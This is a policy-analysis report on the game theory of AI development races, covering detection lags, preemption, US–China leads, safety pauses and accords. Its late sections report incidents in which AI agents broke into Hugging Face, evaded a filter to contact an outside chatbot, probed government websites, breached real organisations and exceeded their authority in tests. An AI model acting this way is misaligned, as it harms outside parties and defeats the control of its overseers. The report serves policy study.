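AI developers use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between when a firm builds a model and when it deploys it, which is when its rival first sees it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

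The table applies their formula to the slower example, with a constant hazard. It shows the longest lag at which neither firm would gain by cheating.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | None |
| 0.11 | 10% | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 11% | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 14% | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 18% | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | 22% or more | Any lag |

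Detection matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because a firm that cheats then risks little and gains a lasting lead. When the danger is very high, a firm would keep to the threshold even if its rival could never catch it cheating, because the extra profit isn't worth the risk to itself. How quickly inspectors must detect cheating therefore depends on how dangerous both firms believe the technology is.

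Quick detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every detection lag in this version of the model. The model also assumes that a hidden system poses no danger until its developer deploys it. If internal systems could escape control, a developer that cheated would face the risk sooner, which might deter it, but its rival could be in danger before knowing anything had changed.

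*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, also examines slow detection. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. If the rival learns immediately, both firms stop by a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival would advance no further. Competition can still take the technology much further than one firm would alone. Under one set of the paper's illustrative values, a firm with no competition would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while the ceiling for two rivals is about 3.5.

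If each firm learns too slowly what the other is doing, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stopped would fall behind while its rival kept advancing and endangering them both. Faster information rules out an endless race, but each firm would still prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped, so the firms overshoot the ceiling. Under some further conditions, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay in getting information.

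Doubts about the rival make this worse. *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that suspect each other of being a type that never stops. With little trust, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With a great deal of trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race for ever. At moderate levels of trust, a partial improvement in detection can eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once, because firms lose less by waiting for confirmation and each prefers to let the other stop first. A further improvement restores that outcome.

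### What verification must achieve

A verification system has to reveal unreleased capabilities before a cheat can gain much from them. It also has to provide evidence that a side is complying. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived yet. Regular reports that a rival is keeping to its limit would remove that doubt.

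The AI Futures Project's July 2026 estimates suggest that inspectors could find nearly all existing AI chips and would have plenty of time to detect any cheating that used the rest, but these are planning estimates for an agreement that doesn't exist.

Counting chips also doesn't show how a developer is using its declared computers. A company could discover a better training method even in a data centre that inspectors visit every week. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from an outside group such as METR, which tests AI models, could work inside companies and track their unreleased models. This would shorten the lag, as long as the evaluators saw all the important work and could report it promptly to the other side. But rivals in different countries would have to trust that the evaluators weren't spies.

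### When a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy wins. The winner incurs a cost, I, and its system is aligned with probability π. An aligned system is worth V to the winner and, in the simplest case, nothing to the loser. If the system is misaligned, both players lose D.

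The winner's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the loser's is −(1 − π)D. The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them, as it does between two racers in RAND's one-shot model. A player prefers to deploy first if V is greater than I/π.

Suppose I is 10 and π is 60 per cent. A player then deploys once AGI is worth more than about 17, whether the loss from a disaster would be 100 or 1,000. It expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 83 when the loss would be 100, or more than 683 when it would be 1,000. Between 17 and the higher threshold, the player deploys even though it expects to lose, because it would lose more if its rival deployed first. The paper calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

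The paper contrasts this result with that of Abraham and colleagues, whose model allows cooperation when the expected harm is large enough. It attributes the difference to timing, because the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race begins, while its own players are already racing. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leading firm that is already racing will still slow down if the hazard is high enough.

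The results differ because the preemption model assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the danger. If one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk immediately, at least until its rival overtakes it, and the rival may then slow down too.

The preemption paper's own extension shows how much depends on this assumption. It allows a different probability, πᵣ, that the rival's system would be aligned. A player then deploys if V is above

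(I − D(π − πᵣ))/π.

The paper applies this formula to players who think they are more careful than their rivals. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and a player puts its rival's chance of success at 50 per cent instead of 60, the threshold falls from 17 to zero. The player would then deploy even if the prize were worthless, to stop its rival from deploying something more dangerous. Here a larger disaster makes the race worse, because it increases the benefit of keeping a careless rival from winning.

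The formula can also give the opposite result, with a larger catastrophe deterring deployment. Suppose that if a player held back, its rival would feel less pressure and use the extra time to raise its chance of success to 70 per cent. The threshold then rises to 33 if the disaster would mean a loss of 100, and to 183 if the loss would be 1,000. Whether the threat of disaster restrains a racer therefore depends on what it thinks its rival would do with more time.

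The preemption model assumes that a player's rival is equally advanced, ready to deploy, and certain to do so. The player's restraint then changes only who causes the disaster. The model applies poorly earlier in the race, when both sides can still respond to each other and a delay gives safety research time to advance.

The paper proposes two ways to change the players' incentives. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize with the loser. If a disaster in the example above meant a loss of 100, the winner would have to give up about 44 per cent of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. Either arrangement would need an authority that could enforce it on the winner, and the paper acknowledges that no developer could deposit enough to cover the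 full damage from a global catastrophe.

It also warns about verification. As long as inspections show that a rival is years from AGI, a leader can take the time to be careful. But near the end of the race, a laggard could learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Short races and long ones

RAND's repeated game, a version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, also implies that cooperation is harder when AGI is close. The two countries choose their pace in every round. With probability p, AGI doesn't arrive, and they collect whatever their AI has earned so far and choose again. Otherwise, AGI arrives and the game ends.

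If the countries cannot change pace during the race, cooperation depends partly on these interim earnings. In the earlier example, racing alone improves a country's expected share of the prizes by k = 1.6. If the shared harm, c, is 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. When AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable only if careful development earns at least 0.6 more per round than racing alone. When the chance is 10 per cent, a difference of about 0.07 is enough, because the countries expect to collect interim earnings for much longer.

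Countries that can react to each other need less help. Suppose both use a grim trigger, so that one country's decision to accelerate makes both accelerate for ever. Without any interim earnings, the condition for cooperation in the RAND report becomes

c > (1 − p)k.

In a one-shot game, cooperation is stable only if c is greater than k. With repeated play, a side that cheats improves its odds only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it faces the higher risk of a race no matter when AGI arrives. In the example, cooperation becomes stable once p is above 37.5 per cent.

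A round in this game is the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within a year. If a round lasts a year, sustaining cooperation requires the harm, c, to be above 1.28, so a harm of 1 isn't enough. If a round lasts a month, c only has to be above 0.2. An inspection system that works well while AGI is a decade away could therefore be too slow once AGI is a year away.

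Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, though they acknowledge that it could rise as knowledge accumulates. They also point out that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma would collapse if both sides knew which round would be the last. Neither side would have a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither could be punished there for cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

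In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine the length of a race without assuming that developers calculate their best strategy. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Developers earn something in each round, and the one that finishes first wins a much larger prize. A safe developer pays a small cost in every round. An unsafe one works s times as fast, but a setback may wipe out its earnings.

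In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. If all developers work unsafely, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only if they avoid a setback. As a group, they do better by working safely if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But safe work spreads through the population only if the risk is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one.

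If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between them, developers would all be better off working safely, but unsafe work takes over. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps in this range. Above 78 per cent, developers become careful without regulation, and below 33 per cent, regulation would hold back work that benefits them.

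Long races favour caution, because developers have more to lose from a setback and the final prize is worth less per round. In one simulation with a 60 per cent risk, unsafe developers dominate short races, while safe developers and conditional developers take over in long ones. Conditional developers start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. They do better than developers who are always safe when regulators rarely catch unsafe work, and worse when regulators catch it often.

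Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races because it would raise social welfare, which they measure by the developers' average earnings. They report that the results also hold if a setback harms everyone in the race, but a loss of control would harm billions of people who aren't in it. Counting those people would make risk-taking much harder to justify.

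### What makes rivals race so fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the reasons for racing by modeling three companies during a takeoff period. This period runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs the time at each dangerous level of capability.

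The model starts from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The table shows the model's results with different reasons for racing removed. The 37-month figure comes from applying the paper's formula.

| | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
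| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger that its own work creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, or 8.3 per cent in the paper's terms. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and another 0.5 points arise because each company ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. Under a rule that treats all the companies alike, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, because the rule doesn't change who wins.

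How much of the benefit of a common rule comes from removing the contest depends on the order of the calculation. In the model, removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from a common rule. If the companies already count all the danger they create, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the risk of a full-speed takeoff is 25 per cent instead of 75.

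The paper also did not measure how strongly the prize depends on speed. It chose a value that would make racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, as the example assumed. With that value, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If the prize depended half as strongly on speed, the companies would spend about 8 per cent on capability and the risk would be 49 per cent.

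One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its capability work to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The total risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. Even a common rule limited to delaying the end of takeoff by at most 12 months would do somewhat better than one company's restraint, lowering the risk to 47 per cent.

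Companies also respond to better safety by racing faster. If each had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, they would raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, or to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. For the same reason, the paper predicts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

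This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research favours pacing. In their model, a firm can avoid all the danger by staying at the threshold, and it gives up less growth by doing so when safety research is faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has no such safe speed, and more safety work makes each step forward less dangerous. Whether better safety slows a race may therefore depend on whether developers can identify a safe level of capability and stay below it.

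The paper finds that the companies would also slow to the pace of a common rule if they all published their discoveries about capability immediately. Nobody could then get ahead by working faster, and each company's work would make the frontier they all shared more dangerous. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

Each company in this model also chooses one level of spending and keeps to it, so it can't respond when a rival speeds up. The results show how strong the temptation to race is, but not whether the companies could keep an agreement. The temptation would be greatest under a common rule, where one more month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 per cent, because a company acting alone would wait another month only if that reduced the hazard by at least 8.3 per cent.

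## Whether developers and states use a lead for safety

Each side's lead is known in the models but harder to measure in practice, where it also depends on who is racing whom. In 2026 the best American companies were often only weeks apart, while the United States was about seven months ahead of China.

### How large the leads are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the top model changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

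This makes companies' leads look shorter than they are, because a model's time at the top ends even when its own company replaces it. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts only 12 changes between companies over a longer period. If both counts use the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were a company overtaking itself. Some of the others may be noise. In data to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with margins of error that are several points wide and largely overlap.

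Two other estimates from 2026 concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May, Epoch AI found that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025.

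None of these figures directly measures the gap between the United States and China. The lead on the index has passed only between American models, so the seven-week figure reflects competition within one country. Some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed, so the lag of open models doesn't measure how far China is behind. AISI tested Chinese models only on hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

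Epoch AI's direct estimate is that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, based on tests in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics (CAISI, 2026).

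### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI notes that on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a longer lag of three to six months. Developers can choose which results to publish, and they can train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. It adds that private testers may exaggerate the lag if they run the models through companies that serve them badly.

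Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, produced the widest disagreement about the gap between Chinese and American models. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot listed, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. British and American government testers found a large gap in hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The American models could also take complete control of the target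 software in about half of 41 further tasks, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any of them.

Percentages can also mislead, because a small percentage gap can represent many months of work. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. But Epoch's index rose only 21 per cent from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

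The newest estimates don't show China catching up. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models lagged by 6 to 7 months in hacking. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on copying. The gap may already be about nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

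### Proposals for spending a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's plan was to use perhaps six months of a two-year lead for a pause. That same share of a seven-month lead would be less than two months. He thought a two-month lead would leave no room for caution, and the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index is shorter than that.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an American company that leads a Chinese rival by about two months when it finds evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned. In one ending, the company races on and humanity loses control. In the slowdown ending, it shuts the system down and returns to older, more transparent ones, from which it builds safer successors. In that ending, it relies on both its lead and computing power that the American government transfers to it from other American companies.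 The project cautioned that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and that it wasn't recommending everything the characters do.

How much a lead of a few months can achieve depends on how long alignment takes. Suppose full precautions would delay a project by two years. In the precipice model, with an enmity of 1, a leader seven months ahead takes 29 per cent of the available precautions, and a leader seven weeks ahead takes 7 per cent.

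Some advocates of caution therefore want to make the lead larger first. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they enforced their chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. The upper end would match Aschenbrenner's two years. Anthropic says such a lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

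### Whose lead it is

The United States could use its whole lead for safety only if the government acted or all the leading American companies agreed to do so. If OpenAI alone stopped development for seven months, Anthropic or Google would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the government weaken the leader's domestic competitors.

Even a government would want to know how quickly its lead would disappear if it slowed down. ChinaTalk disputes the common assumption that Chinese companies would keep their pace and pass American companies that slowed down. It argues that much of China's progress comes from following the United States, so an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and save money by adopting techniques that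 Americans have already shown to work.

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. This should give them a 13-month lead, though Chinese companies recover about half of it through distillation. The table below, calculated for this report, uses these figures to compare the two views of a year-long American slowdown. It measures the lead in months of progress at normal speed.

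| American speed for one year | Lead left if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American work | Lead left if copying always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Three quarters | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| Half | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Complete stop | China leads by 5.5 months | 0.5 months |

In the right-hand column, a 13-month gap shrinks by the progress the Americans give up, and copying then halves what is left. A year at half speed therefore shortens the lead by three months instead of six. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would substantially shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the United States could therefore regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

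This argument depends heavily on how much copying matters, and ChinaTalk says there is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure. American companies are also trying to prevent copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the defences worked, the lead could grow towards 13 months, but the United States would then lose a full month of lead for every month of progress it gave up in a slowdown.

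ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring American companies to test finished models for longer before releasing them. If copying American models saves Chinese companies six months, and releases came six months later, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might barely change. Longer testing would reduce the dangers from public use. It would do much less about loss of control inside the American companies, because they would keep building more capable systems at the same speed.

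### Why a leader might extend its lead

A leader that intends to use its lead for safety can keep putting this off, month after month. A longer lead is always useful, because the leader can't be sure what its rival has built in secret or how much time alignment will need. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Someone worried about alignment could argue that every month of safety work counts too.

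A leader is more likely to slow down if it has decided in advance what would make it do so, for example a test result showing that the next system could evade its controls. It also has to believe that the extra time would be useful. Six months would be much more useful to a company that has a promising safety method but hasn't finished testing it than to one that has no idea how to make its next system safe. The leader must also expect to be ahead, or at least not far behind, when it speeds up again.

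A government may also want a lead for better weapons or faster growth, and it could get both by continuing to develop AI at full speed. Until a leader has to choose between safety and power, nobody can easily tell which it wants a long lead for. A rival will therefore find it hard to believe a leader's promise to use its lead for safety later, especially when the promise comes with export controls against that rival.

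### Whether parity erodes caution

The precipice model predicts that closely matched rivals take fewer precautions, and testing times at OpenAI fit this prediction. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, when no rival was close. By April 2025, when several companies were alternating in the lead, some testers had less than a week for a new model. Competition may not be the only reason for the shorter tests, because companies had also automated many of them and gained experience with earlier models.

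Company policies provide more direct evidence. Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the model's prediction, since the company's stated willingness to pause now depends on the size of its lead.

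OpenAI made a related exception in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The exception depends on what a rival does, regardless of the size of the lead. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment responded similarly to unsafe opponents.

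These policies describe what companies think they would do. In the second half of 2026, several companies did slow down, though none had a large lead. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

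OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A few days later, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53. OpenAI therefore had little or no lead when it paused.

OpenAI stopped again in late September, when it was behind Anthropic, which had just released Claude Opus 5.5 with a score of 58. OpenAI said it would suspend other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this to an agent that evaded a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release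 of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

Anthropic slowed some of its work too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside tests of hacking ability and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies voluntarily paused some of their work within six months of the newsletter Transformer's February report on Anthropic's policy, which was titled *The end of voluntary pauses*.

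### Why pauses after incidents are weak tests

These pauses show that companies can be cautious even at parity. They are much weaker evidence about whether a larger lead would have made the companies more careful. For that, we would need to compare similar companies that faced similar dangers with different leads, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused after something had gone wrong.

An incident changes how dangerous a company believes AI to be. In the hypothetical payoff table, greater alignment difficulty alone turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A company could therefore become more careful after an incident but still be less careful than it would have been with a secure lead.

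A company that causes an accident also risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. By mid-September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A company may stop to limit the harm to itself and still ignore the dangers it creates for everyone else.

A pause can set a developer back less when its rivals have troubles of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their work in August, so neither could take full advantage of the other's delay. Both pauses were also partial. OpenAI paused only some of its training and released Astra soon afterwards, and Anthropic released two new models in September. Stopping all work for two weeks would have taken up a large share of a seven-week stay at the top.

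The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of caution, because OpenAI reportedly acted on test results before releasing the model. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product and the failure came after months of damaging publicity. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model, one in its Muse series, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). We don't know whether Meta would have released that model if it had been closer to the lead.

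The top position in Epoch's index changes often, so researchers could run a better test by comparing how long the same company tested its models, and which safeguards it added, when it was ahead and when it was behind. They would need to allow for how dangerous each model was, and companies would have to publish more about how they test.

### Experiments and simulation exercises

Laboratory experiments can control the size of a lead, but so far they offer only limited support for the models. Fernández Domingos and Han found that being behind had only a weak and uncertain effect, and their experiment left out the shared danger that would matter most in an AI race.

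Role-playing exercises include that danger and allow players to negotiate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. The paper reports that races made the simulated world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

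The paper relies on what the facilitators observed, and they did not assign leads at random, so it can't show how much more careful a player becomes with a larger lead. Players also know that nobody will die, and a few hours of play can't reproduce the pressure of investors, elections or years of rivalry. A stronger experiment would assign leads at random, make a disaster wipe out everybody's earnings, and let players see and respond to each other's choices.

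### Attempts to change the game

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the speed of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, who heads xAI, posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

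The favourable replies are weak evidence that the companies would slow down together. In an assurance game, a company that says it would welcome a slowdown may well join one. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each company also benefits if its rivals slow down, so it has reason to praise the idea even if it would break the agreement. OpenAI may have called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September for the same reason, since binding rules would restrain its competitors too, but such rules are still the sort of enforcement that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires.

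The promise about evaluators is easier to check, and keeping it could make cheating harder to hide, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But monitoring only helps if there is an agreement to monitor, and the two companies made firm promises only about the evaluators. Letting evaluators in also slows a company much less than a common limit on capabilities would.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it adds no legal penalty for racing. Audits could build trust if competitors learned the results, but no Chinese developer signed. On the day of the signing,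 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and in early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

The American and Chinese governments have also started to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An incident channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The talks could also show each government how worried the other is, which would make mutual restraint easier.

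Neither measure limits what either country may build. Ten days before the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the* (2026) that both countries were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. They may have different goals, though. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April that some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but China's policymakers and its AI industry as a whole focus more on several other AI races. If he is right, China may have less to lose from a limit on superintelligence than many Americans assume, provided the limit leaves it free to develop and use ordinary AI.
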